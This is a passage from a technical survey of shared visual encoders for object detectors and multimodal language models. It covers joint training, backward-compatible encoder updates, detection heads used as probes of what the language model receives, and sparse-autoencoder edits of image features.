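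In an appendix, the LLMDet paper tests whether the improved detector can in turn help a multimodal language model. It compares a model that combines features from LLMDet and a SigLIP encoder with one that combines features from the original detector and SigLIP. With LLMDet, the perception score on MME, a broad test of image understanding, rose from 1207 to 1297, and the cognition score rose from 256 to 264. Accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, stayed at 61.2%. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image, the three scores fell by between 0.1 and 0.6 points. The evidence that training a detector with a language model makes it a better encoder for such a model is therefore mixed.

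Both components improved in a test on a driving system. *SOLVE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) connects one visual encoder to a fast driving planner and to a multimodal language model that also plans routes. The encoder condenses images from several cameras into 384 vectors, and its training tasks include object and lane detection. Chen and colleagues first trained the encoder and language model on questions about driving scenes. They then trained the planner on frozen features, and finally trained everything together with no part frozen.

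Chen and colleagues measured the average distance between the planned positions and those of a human driver over the next three seconds. With shared features, the fast planner's error fell from 32.5 to 31.0 centimetres, and the language model's from 29.0 to 28.4. They think that training on question answering helped the encoder represent what matters for planning, such as vehicles the car has to avoid, better than detection training alone did.

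The comparison tests sharing and joint training together, so it can't separate their effects. The error measure is also not very sensitive to vision. In the same paper's comparison of published methods, a simple network that uses the car's own motion and no images has an average error of about 35 centimetres. Both components also planned routes, and tasks that similar may benefit more from the same features than object detection and question answering would.

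### Cases where tuning for one task hurt another

Another driving experiment had the opposite result for some models. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, added a training loss based on object detection to six driving models. The loss made the features of two scenes more alike when the detected objects, the route and the car's future path were similar. Four of the models used an older type of encoder called a ResNet, and in these the loss acted on the same features that the planner used. Their driving scores fell by 0.14 to 0.94 points on a 100-point scale.

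The other two models were vision transformers with register tokens, extra tokens that summarise the scene and correspond to no single patch. When the loss acted on these tokens instead, the scores rose by 1.41 and 1.31 points. One of the unmodified models had a standard deviation of about a point between training runs, so the smallest of the four drops means little alone, though all four were in the same direction. The team also tried blocking the loss's gradient before it reached the ResNet encoders while adding a second loss based on segmentation. This combination scored above the original models but no better than the segmentation loss alone, so blocking the gradient avoided the harm without adding any benefit.

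Perception Encoder shows that detection and language can work best with features from different layers, even when the encoder isn't tuned for either. Bolya and colleagues froze the contrastive version of the encoder and trained new components on features from each of several layers. Detection worked best with features from about layer 40 of 50, and question answering with those from layer 47. Tracking objects by directly comparing patches worked best at layer 32. From layer 33 onwards, some background tokens begin to collect information about the whole image, which helps with meaning but not with matching patches. By the last layer, the features have lost much of their spatial order, and performance on several tasks drops sharply.

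A shared system could still use a single layer with a modest loss in performance. When the encoder was fine-tuned with a language model, the average score was 78.1 with the projector at layer 47 and 76.9 at layer 41, which is close to the best layer for detection. At layer 50, the last layer, it was 75.9. Most of that drop came from questions about text, charts and documents, where the score was 65.5 at layer 41 and 56.6 at layer 50.

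If the detection head uses the output of layer 40 and the projector uses the output of layer 47, an update that changes only layers 41 to 47 can't affect the detector unless the language model sends it a signal.

Tuning for a narrow spatial task can also remove information that other tasks need. Bolya and colleagues trained a version of the encoder to match only the outlines produced by the segmentation model SAM 2.1. Tracking improved, but the last layer became worse for every other spatial task they tested, including detection. Neighbouring patches of one object now had similar features, but two cats in the same photograph had dissimilar ones. They avoided this in their final spatial version by also training it on features from layer 41 of the original encoder.

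Encoders trained without captions can be strong at spatial tasks but weak at reading text. DINOv2 is one example. When Bolya and colleagues connected it to a language model, the combined system averaged 30.0 on questions about text, charts and documents, compared with 60.8 for the contrastive Perception Encoder and 72.4 for its language version. A team that chose its shared encoder by detection accuracy alone could therefore end up with a language model that is bad at reading text in images, such as street signs.

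In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026) gave language models features from encoders that other researchers had already tuned for detection or segmentation. They kept each encoder frozen and trained a new projector and the language model in the same way each time. Detection training often helped. With ViTDet-B, the smallest detection-trained transformer, the model averaged 43.7 across four benchmarks that test locating objects from descriptions. With ViTDet-L, a larger encoder from the same family, it averaged only 13.1.

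Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla call this localization collapse. It also occurred in two sizes of VMamba, an encoder that scans the grid of patches in four directions instead of using attention. Segmentation-trained versions of VMamba did not collapse, and scored between 43.5 and 45.1. To find the cause, the researchers kept the detection-trained encoders' weights unchanged and either gave the projector three layers instead of two or resized the images to a 512 × 512 square instead of the long rectangle used in VMamba's detection training.

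| Detection-trained encoder | Original setup | Larger projector | Square images | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTDet-L | 13.1 | 44.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| VMamba-T | 14.9 | 37.9 | 44.5 | 46.8 |
| VMamba-B | 15.0 | 16.2 | 45.6 | 46.9 |

ViTDet-L recovered with no change to its weights or input, so its features already contained the locations, but the smaller projector did not pass them on in a usable form. For VMamba-B, image shape mattered much more. General question answering suffered less than localization but followed the same pattern. VMamba-T scored 62.1 before detection training, 58.1 after it and 64.2 with square images.

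These experiments resemble the case of a team attaching a language model to its existing detector's encoder, but Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla measured only the language side. They used the same random seed throughout, and the versions of VMamba with and without detection training also processed images of different sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of detection training. It does indicate that a low score on the language side is not enough to show that the encoder is at fault, since a new projector or a different image size may fix the problem.

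### Replacing the encoder

Joint training lets each component adjust as the features change. Later updates often don't, because different teams may maintain the detector and the language model. For example, the detection team might install a new encoder and retrain the detection head on it without retraining the projector or the language model.

In the three-feature example, a new encoder can cause an error in the language model even if it is just as good as the old one. For one photograph, the old features are (2, 1, 0), which give a detector score of 3 and a language score of 1. The new encoder represents the same information in the opposite order, as (0, 1, 2). Retraining changes the detector's weights from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1), so its score is still 3. The language side keeps its weights of (0, 1, 1), so its score rises from 1 to 3. A probe trained on the new features would succeed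 because they contain the same information, so only a test of the language model on those features would reveal the error.

The team could keep the old encoder running for the language model, but that loses the compute saved by sharing a single forward pass. It could also retrain the projector, and perhaps the language model. Some evidence suggests that such connections can be rebuilt. Bolya and colleagues took the language version of their encoder, which was tuned with Llama, and connected it to a Qwen model by training a new projector and the Qwen model. The combination averaged 72.9 on questions about text, charts and documents, against 72.4 with a larger Llama model. However, they replaced the language model and kept the encoder, whereas an encoder update does the reverse and also changes the detector's input.

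Research on image search offers a way to avoid retraining. A search service stores one feature vector for each image, and a new encoder normally makes all of those vectors useless. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) explains that backward-compatible training prevents this by keeping the old model's classifier fixed while the new encoder learns. The new encoder has to produce features that the old classifier still labels correctly, which keeps the new features aligned with the old ones.

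The same idea could apply to a shared encoder, with the old projector and language model in the role of the fixed classifier. Developers would train the new encoder f₁ and the new detection head g₁ on

L = L_det(g₁(f₁(x))) + λ · L_lang(h(P(f₁(x)), t)),

while P and h stay frozen. This is the summed loss from joint training, except that the language side can no longer adapt. All the adjustment has to come from the encoder and the detector, so the two goals may conflict more.

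In image search, too, backward-compatible models are frequently less accurate than models trained without the compatibility constraint, as *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* notes. *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) describes the same trade-off and tries to ease it by loosening the constraint where it limits the new model. It also describes an earlier method that adds dimensions to the new features, so they can hold new information alongside the part that must stay compatible. In a shared system, the old projector could keep using the compatible part while a new detection head used all the dimensions.

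Alternatively, developers can leave the new encoder unconstrained and train a small network to translate between its features and the old encoder's. A shared system has to translate new features into the old format, for the component that nobody has retrained, whereas search services often translate stored vectors from the old format into the new one. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* proposes translations in both directions, and favours orthogonal ones, which preserve lengths and angles, for translating new features into the old format. Reversing the order of three features is orthogonal, so it would restore the language score in the example exactly, but no translation can restore information that the new encoder has dropped.

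Search services can also spread an update over time. *RELAY* (2026) first updates the encoder for search queries, then gradually replaces the stored image vectors, measuring search quality along the way. A live shared system has no such intermediate stage, because both components receive every new image in the new format once the new encoder is running.

It's uncertain how well these methods would transfer to a detector and a language model. Image search typically compares one vector per image, whereas these components use hundreds of patch tokens and depend on each token's position. A translation that works well on average could still blur the small region that contains the cyclist. However, the usual tests may be harder than a typical update. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) follows the standard practice of training each new model from scratch,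 so that it can't inherit compatibility from the old one. A team that fine-tunes its existing encoder starts with features that both components can already use, and it can measure how far each component's outputs move on a fixed set of images during training.

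## What can the detector reveal about what the language model was given?

A detection head trained on a frozen encoder can serve as a probe. If it draws a correct box around a bicycle, the patch tokens contain enough information to find the bicycle, and a language model that receives the same tokens has access to that information. The head also gives the bicycle's position and size, unlike a linear probe that only tests for a bicycle, so a researcher can check whether the language model's answer concerns the same object.

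Comparing the detector's boxes with the language model's answers works best with an ordinary detector that has a fixed list of classes. It is harder with ContextDET, whose detector depends on the language model, and with Groma, whose detector gives no labels.

Most published evidence comes from reading the features without a detection head, for example by matching an image to a sentence or training a linear probe. It shows whether a language model can leave visual information unused, but it doesn't measure how well a detection head would reveal this.

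### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a researcher runs the detector and the language model on many street photographs, asking the language model whether each one contains a bicycle. The table gives the most natural explanation for each outcome, along with alternatives.

| Detector | Language model | Likely diagnosis | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a bicycle | Reports it | The features show the bicycle and the language model uses them | The language model guessed from the scene or the question; both components made the same mistake |
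| Finds a bicycle | Does not report it | The language model did not use information in the features | The detector raised a false alarm; the projector or token averaging lost the bicycle; the two use different words for the object |
| Finds none | Reports one | The language model invented the bicycle | The detector missed it, scored it below the threshold or has no class for it |
| Finds none | Does not report one | The photograph or the features contain no bicycle | Both readouts failed on information that was there |

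Human annotations let the researcher separate the detector's errors from the language model's. Without annotations, the share of disagreements caused by detector errors depends on how common the object is. For example, a detector might report a bicycle in 90% of photographs that contain one and 3% of those that don't, while the language model does so in 80% and 2%. If their errors are independent and 100 of 1,000 photographs contain a bicycle, the detector will report a bicycle that the language model does not in about 44 photographs. About 26 of these contain no bicycle, so most of the apparent cases of unused information are false alarms. If 500 of the photographs contain a bicycle, about 90 of the 105 such disagreements involve a real one.

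With a shared encoder, the two components' errors are unlikely to be independent. A pattern on a wall that produces bicycle-like features could mislead both, and the researcher would then see them agree. Changing the detector's score threshold can also move a photograph to a different row.

Removing an object from an image can show whether a model guessed it from the surroundings. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, erased objects from COCO photographs and filled the gaps with realistic background. For their control set, they kept only objects that a model named in the original photograph but not in the edited one. The same check would work for a detector, which might also infer a bicycle from a cycle lane and a helmet.

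### Does LLaVA's encoder recognise the objects that LLaVA gets wrong?

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined whether LLaVA-1.5's encoder, CLIP, held information that LLaVA failed to use when it made mistakes. They used the random split of POPE, in which half the questions name an object in the photograph and half name a randomly chosen absent one. For the questions LLaVA answered wrongly, they tested CLIP alone on the same photographs. They judged whether the object was present by the similarity between CLIP's encodings of the image and the phrase "A photo of a [object]".

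CLIP answered 83.0% of these questions correctly, with a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that the encoder recognises the objects and that the language model causes most of the errors.

This evidence is weaker than the accuracy figure suggests. The three numbers imply that the object was present in about 82% of the questions, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 82%. Most of LLaVA's errors here were failures to report a real object, although "hallucination" usually means inventing one. CLIP accepted nearly all the present objects but rejected only about 15% of the absent ones, so when LLaVA invented an object, CLIP usually made the same mistake. A low similarity threshold could explain both rates, and ruling that out would require knowing how often CLIP rejects absent objects when LLaVA answers correctly.

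A second experiment compared LLaVA's word probabilities with and without the image. The average KL divergence between the two was 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones. The image therefore influenced the wrong answers less, as one would expect if LLaVA was relying on language habits. But image features that represented the object only weakly could produce the same pattern.

The correction that Ren and colleagues propose is better evidence of unused information. If l_m is a word's score with the image and l_u its score without it, the corrected score is

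l = l_m + α · (l_m − l_u),

which increases the image's influence. In the stronger version, α is larger when the two sets of scores are similar. On the random split with COCO photographs, this version raised LLaVA's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.0%, its precision from 92.1% to 97.3% and its recall from 72.8% to 76.1%. The correction changes neither the features nor the weights, so the visual information behind the improvement had already reached the language model's output. It recovered only about an eighth of the missed objects, however.

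Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They also tested CLIP by text matching, using the sentence "There is a/an [object] in the image" with one present and one absent object for each image. They used all three POPE splits, including the popular split, whose absent objects are common in the dataset, and the adversarial split, whose absent objects often appear alongside the ones in the photograph.

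| Accuracy (%) | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text matching | 83.33 | 87.30 | 86.00 |
| LLaVA-7B | 87.42 | 86.63 | 85.13 |
| LLaVA-13B | 91.33 | 88.33 | 84.33 |

Jing and colleagues' table doesn't show a consistent advantage for either the encoder or the full model. They emphasise the random split, where LLaVA-13B scores eight points higher than its own encoder, CLIP, and conclude that the encoder is a source of hallucinations. On the adversarial split, however, CLIP scores higher than both versions of LLaVA. CLIP also has its lowest score on the random split, although unrelated objects should be the easiest to reject.

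They also gave the language model a written list of the objects in each photograph instead of the image. LLaVA's version of the language model scored between 99% and 100% on all three splits, so it can answer such questions when the information is in words. But finding a word in a list is much easier than recognising an object from patch tokens. The projector lost little of the information they tested for. A linear probe that classified ImageNet photographs scored 71.97% on the projector's input and 70.83% on its output.

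### How the choice of readout produces both results

The two results are compatible, partly because Ren and colleagues tested CLIP only on questions that LLaVA got wrong. Suppose LLaVA answers 91.33% of questions correctly and CLIP 83.33%, and their errors are independent. Of 1,000 questions, LLaVA would get about 87 wrong, and CLIP would get 72 of those right. That is 83%, the figure Ren and colleagues report, even though CLIP is less accurate overall. Similarly, LLaVA would get 152 of CLIP's 167 mistakes right. The two experiments used different prompts and possibly different thresholds, so the close match may be a coincidence, but the example shows how testing only on one model's mistakes makes the other look better by comparison.

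CLIP's text matching compares a phrase with one vector for the whole image, and a small bicycle may have little effect on that vector. LLaVA receives 576 patch tokens instead, so it can do better than CLIP's text matching while using only information from CLIP's encoder. A detection head also works from the patch tokens, which makes it a fairer comparison with LLaVA for small objects.

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tested three CLIP-based models while limiting how much the encoder mixed information among patches. It found that the language model largely recovered the lost performance by doing more of that mixing itself. If a detection head can't do the same, it could miss an object that the language model correctly reports.

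The task also matters. *Blinded by Language* finds that multimodal language models score 10–15% below their own encoders on tasks such as object recognition but do considerably better on counting and relations. It attributes part of the recognition gap to scoring, because a model that writes free text can lose points for the format of its answer or for not following instructions.

### Visual tasks on which the encoder does better

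In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison. They used models that each connect one of four frozen encoders to the same language model, so an encoder's weights were identical whether they tested it alone or inside the full model. As a baseline, they asked the full model the same questions with a blank image.

In three of the six tasks, one image has one marked point and a second image has four, and the model must choose the one that matches. In semantic correspondence, the match is the same part of another object, such as the left leg of a different animal. In affordance, it is a part with the same function, and in low-level matching, it is the same spot in a scene under different lighting or from a different angle. To test the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues picked the point whose patch features were most similar to those of the reference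 point. This requires no training, so the result can't be due to a powerful head. For depth, however, they trained a head to estimate distance, and this is the closest of their readouts to a detection head.

| Accuracy (%) | DINOv2 alone | Full model with DINOv2 | Same model, blank image | CLIP alone | Full model with CLIP | Same model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
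| Low-level matching | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Affordance | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Finding the different 3D object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

On most of these tasks, the full models did little better with the image than without it. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when tested alone, but the full model that used it was not the best on any. A researcher who judged these encoders by the language model's answers would therefore rank them wrongly.

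Fu and colleagues then tested where the information was lost. The same readouts usually still worked on the image tokens inside the projector and the language model, although performance on a few tasks dropped at the last layer. Learning a better prompt from 1,000 examples helped only slightly. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, and on the correspondence tasks it increased attention to the marked points. This suggests that the language model was the main bottleneck.

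These models learned to use images only through a trained projector while the language model stayed frozen, which may have exaggerated the gap. But the team found the same kind of drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained for use with their language models. InternVL also failed when its encoder's features did not support the task, so the language model isn't always the cause.

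Several studies have found that multimodal models leave some visual information unused. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), linear probes on the features of two small models reached at least 99.47% on a judgment about two circles and on counting line crossings, tasks that the complete models often failed. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) probed four models for the slant of textured surfaces and found the bottleneck where the vision side connects to the language model. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) improved the accuracy of several model families without training by highlighting the image regions that the deeper layers already focused on.

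These tasks can involve things without names, such as a point on an animal's leg, whereas an ordinary detector's classes have common names like "bicycle" and "van". *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that vision-language models do best when the thing they have to identify has a name. The gap between the features and the answers may therefore be much smaller for a detector's classes, which would fit the mixed results on POPE.

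### When the detector finds the object but the system picks another

A request such as "the van behind the cyclist" requires the system to choose the right van as well as find the vans. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, studied this choice with a frozen detector, Grounding DINO, and frozen multimodal language models, mainly Qwen2.5-VL. The detector proposed 300 boxes without seeing the request. The language model processed the image and the request, and a small trained head used the model's final internal vector to choose a box. The detector and the language model had separate encoders, so the experiment is about how to divide up errors, not the effects of sharing an encoder.

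If c is the fraction of requests for which some box covers the right object, and s the fraction of those for which the head chooses a correct box, then

accuracy = c · s.

On RefCOCOg, a standard test of such descriptions, c was at least 99.8%, so nearly all the errors came from selection. The simplest head chose correctly 83.7% of the time and the best one 88.5%, compared with 86.6% when Qwen2.5-VL generated the coordinates itself. The correct box was usually among the simplest head's top five, so its errors tended to come from misordering a few good candidates.

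The language model's vector already contained much of the information about where the correct box was. A linear probe on the vector explained 68% of the variation in the position of the box's centre, compared with 6% when the model had not received the image. Selection accuracy also fell by 15 to 18 points without the image.

The heads did much worse on unfamiliar objects. On a set of photographs where most objects belonged to classes outside the heads' training data, the detector's boxes covered 88.6% of the targets, but the best head was right only 28.0% of the time, so s = 0.280 / 0.886, or about 32%. Qwen2.5-VL's own coordinates were right 77.4% of the time. Training the simple head on some of these objects raised its accuracy on the rest from 24% to 47%. A head can therefore fail because of its training data even when the model it is probing has the necessary information.

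Ma and colleagues also trained a network, in effect a probe of the language model's internal vector, to judge whether the requested object was in the image. The probe was slightly better than the model's own yes-or-no probability at rejecting descriptions taken from other photographs, the kind of negative example the probe had trained on. On every public benchmark with absent objects, including POPE, the model's plain yes-or-no answer was better. On one benchmark that used altered descriptions, the model rejected 87–91% of them and the probe rejected 33–38%. On these benchmarks, the language model used the available information better than the probe did.

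### Does a correct answer require a precise location?

If the detector draws a poor box around the van, the language model may still answer correctly that the cyclist is in front of it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, tested whether language models need accurate locations to answer such questions. They used 614 photographs of household objects in simple arrangements, each with a target, such as a mug, and a reference object, such as a chair. The models wrote box coordinates as text and answered multiple-choice questions about how the two objects were arranged. The team then replaced the tokens covering one of the objects with an average image token, just before the tokens entered the language model.

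The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Location scores are averages over three overlap thresholds.

| Tokens replaced | Target location (%) | Reference location (%) | Relation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Target and a one-token border | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Reference | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| Reference and a one-token border | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |

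Qwen2.5-VL lost most of its ability to draw a box around the target but could still identify the target's position relative to the other object almost as well as before. LLaVA-7B adds little evidence because it scored 24.8% on relations even with every token in place, which is about the 25% expected by chance. LLaVA-13B scored only 40.2%.

Liu and colleagues replaced only one object's tokens at a time, so their experiment does not show that a model can answer without any information about the objects' positions. In a simple scene, the other object's position may have been enough. The encoder had also mixed some information about the missing object into nearby tokens before the replacement, which may be why removing the border reduced accuracy more. When they blocked attention from the later text tokens to the objects' tokens in every layer, relation accuracy fell much further. They conclude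 that the models need a rough layout of the objects but not exact boundaries.

In a shared system, therefore, a loose or missing box is weak evidence that the language model guessed a relation. However, the study tested coordinates that the language model wrote, and a separate detection head might lose accuracy under different conditions.

### Limits of a detection head as a probe

As with any probe, a successful detection doesn't show that the language model uses the information. In LLaVA-7B, Liu and colleagues could decode the positions of image tokens from the middle layers, yet the model's answers about relations stayed at chance. Probes can also succeed partly by guessing from context. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that probes overstate how much a model relies on the image unless researchers also test with the image removed. To find out whether the language model uses a feature,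 researchers have to change that feature and see whether the model's answer changes.

A powerful head may also compute something that cannot be read directly from the features. Suppose two features, a and b, can each be 0 or 1, and an object is present exactly when they differ. The features determine the answer, but a linear probe with a threshold can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a small network with one hidden layer can classify all four. DINOv3's detector has 100 million trainable parameters, so its success is weak evidence of how easily a language model could extract the same boxes. Comparing the detector with a linear probe on the same patch tokens would give some idea.

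A failed detection is just as hard to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) trained probes on 14 frozen encoders and compared each probe's score with those of 1,000 probes trained on shuffled answers. A score no better than the shuffled ones meant the probe had recovered little. The encoder's features could still have contained the information, since the probes used averaged features and the averaging may have removed it. Similarly, if a detector has no class for cargo bikes, its failure to report one doesn't show whether the features distinguish cargo bikes from ordinary bicycles.

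The detection head and the language model may not receive the same features. In Perception Encoder, for example, the two work best with features from different layers. The visual information can also change inside the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information useful for outlining objects built up over the first two thirds of the language model's layers and then dropped steeply.

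Resolution can matter as much as depth. InternVL-3.5 processes a small version of the whole image along with enlarged sections of it. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's tokens in the small version, the model's localisation score fell by 36.4 points, compared with 9.7 when they replaced those in the enlarged sections. A detector attached only to the enlarged sections could find a bicycle in features that the language model relies on much less for location. To test what the language model received, a researcher would train the detector's head on the tokens that enter the projector, at the same resolution and after any averaging. They would then train a second head on the projector's output to see what the projector lost.

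## What can be learned by editing the shared features?

Editing the patch tokens can test whether the detection head or the language model relies on the information that probing finds in them, which probing can't show. Researchers change that information, keep everything else the same and measure how each component's output changes. They often use a sparse autoencoder to choose what to change. Published experiments have measured the answers of language models and the outputs of classification and segmentation heads, but apparently none has measured a detector and a language model together.

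### Why correlations don't predict the effect of an edit

Suppose one feature represents a bicycle's frame and another its wheels, and the two always appear together in ordinary photographs. If one language model used only the frame feature and another only the wheel feature, both would give the same answers on those photographs. Removing the frame feature would reveal the difference, because only the first model's answers would change.

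*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Unedited examples show only how a model responds to normal variation in its internal vectors. If an edit moves the vectors in a direction outside that variation, the examples are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. Researchers who have the model's weights can instead compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small edit.

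Guo and colleagues tested this on four pairs of text-only language models and sparse autoencoders. Among the edits that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for linear probes. This gap may be partly because the probes covered only the last text position, so they predicted no change when a unit was active elsewhere. The proof is not specific to text, but the percentages could differ for image features.

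### How a sparse autoencoder edits a token

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder of its own, which are separate from the vision encoder. For a patch token v, it computes

a = σ(W_enc · (v − b)) and v̂ = W_dec · a + b.

The entries of a are called units, and there are usually many more of them than there are numbers in v. The function σ sets most units to zero, for example by keeping only the K largest. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b are learned, and v̂ is the reconstruction of the token. In the simplest version, training minimises

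L = |v − v̂|² + λ · Σ|a_j|,

where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity in the units. Researchers then interpret each unit by examining the images or patches that activate it most.

To edit a token, they encode it, change unit k from a_k to a chosen value α, decode the result and pass it on in place of the original. If w_k is the column of W_dec that belongs to unit k, the new token is

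v′ = v̂ + (α − a_k) · w_k.

The result differs from v even when α equals a_k, because the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced CLIP's tokens with reconstructions from an autoencoder called PatchSAE, which lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.25% to 64.82%.

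Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, avoid this cost by adding the reconstruction error v − v̂ back after decoding. The edit then becomes

v′ = v + (α − a_k) · w_k.

Changing a unit from 3 to 0, for instance, subtracts 3w_k from the token and changes nothing else.

### Making LLaVA write about pencils

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* that editing an encoder's features can control what a language model writes. They trained a sparse autoencoder on tokens from layer 22 of LLaVA's CLIP encoder, using two random tokens from each ImageNet training image. The autoencoder had 65,536 units, 64 for each dimension of a token. They inserted it after LLaVA's vision encoder and left the language model unchanged.

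Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. They then set a unit associated with pencils to the same value in every patch token. At first the poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. As they raised the value, the poem began to describe attributes of pencils, and eventually it was only about pencils.

Negative values had the opposite effect. In a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, lowering a knife unit first made LLaVA describe the knives as wooden utensils and then leave them out. It still described the board and the strawberries.

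For a quantitative test, they set one unit at a time to 100 and asked LLaVA to name what was in the image in exactly one word. They used CLIP to measure the similarity between this word and the 16 images that most activated the unit.

| Input | Units tested | Similarity without the edit | Similarity with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

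Pach and colleagues report an improvement of about 22%, which matches the white image's increase over its unedited score. For comparison, ImageNet photographs scored 0.283 on average with their correct class names and 0.185 with random ones. The edits raised the score by about half that difference (0.047 out of 0.098 for the white image).

The test had no control edit of equal size in a random direction, but random disruption is an unlikely explanation because randomly chosen class names scored lower than LLaVA's unedited answers. The test also measured only whether the new concept appeared, not whether LLaVA still described the rest of the image correctly, which is a more serious limitation. The units were the first ones in the autoencoder, which was trained so that its early units reconstruct tokens without the later ones. They may therefore represent broader concepts than most, and rarer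 units might work less well.

### The same kind of edit with a vision head

Stevens and colleagues edited DINOv2's features and measured the effect on a segmentation head, which assigns a category to each patch. They suppressed a "sand" unit in every patch of a beach photograph, then passed the tokens through the encoder's last layer and the head. The head relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" or "water", while its labels for the other patches hardly changed. They also suppressed a "blue feathers" unit in CLIP, which changed a classifier's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such edits work.

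Different heads may also rely on different units. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 32,000 units on DINOv2 and studied linear heads for classification, segmentation and depth. They scored each unit's importance to a head by multiplying its average activation by how closely its direction w_k matched the head's weights. The three heads often shared few important units. The 50 most important units for segmentation all followed the outlines of objects, which could also help a detector place boxes.

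Classification often relied on what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" units. One such unit is active on patches that don't show a rabbit, but only if a rabbit appears elsewhere in the image. A similar unit for bicycles would be active on the road or the van, and an edit limited to the bicycle's patches would miss it.

### Edits that a detector would never receive

Some methods edit the image tokens after the projector, where only the language model uses them. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called VISTA, to avoid interpreting visual units from scratch. VISTA starts with an autoencoder that other researchers trained on a language model's text, and whose units already have written descriptions. It trains the projector with an extra loss so that this autoencoder can also reconstruct the image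 tokens. A patch that shows a dog can then activate a unit labelled "dog".

Kravets and colleagues used these units to remove or replace one object in each of 100 COCO photographs. Another language model then graded the resulting descriptions. An edit scored 2 if it worked without adding false details, 1 if it worked but added some, and 0 if it failed. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Encoder | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
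|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Same edits without VISTA's extra loss | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Method of Pach and colleagues, all patches | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE, object's patches only | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |

VISTA's extra loss clearly helps with DINOv2, but with CLIP it does worse than either method that edits the encoder's features. VISTA's advantage over those methods may therefore come partly from DINOv2, which they didn't use. Kravets and colleagues also found that, with the same language model, the token that most activated an object's unit was inside the object's box in 92.7% of cases with DINOv2 and 20.1% with CLIP. DINOv2 would probably make it easier to edit a bicycle without also changing a van in the same image.

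The scores also show that unwanted changes are common. The method of Pach and colleagues removed the object in 95 of the 100 photographs but added false details in 84 of them.

In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) edit image tokens to improve a language model's answers. They trained an autoencoder on tokens from the model's eighth layer and sorted its units into 64 groups of related concepts. For each question, a small network selects relevant groups and strengthens them in the patches where they are most active. A further step at layer 20 weakens the most dominant directions in the image tokens.

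NeuronEye raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning, from 78.5 to 81.6, and its score on judging distances from 76.2 to 85.7. Without the step at layer 20, the overall score was 80.9, compared with 78.6 when Yan and colleagues assigned units to groups at random, so the choice of units mattered. With NeuronEye, LLaVA-1.6 gained 12.1 points on spatial relations but lost 8.3 on counting.

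In a shared system, neither VISTA nor NeuronEye would change the detector's boxes unless the language model sent the detector a signal. They therefore provide evidence about how a language model uses image features, but not about features that both components share.

### Do units keep their meaning after adaptation?

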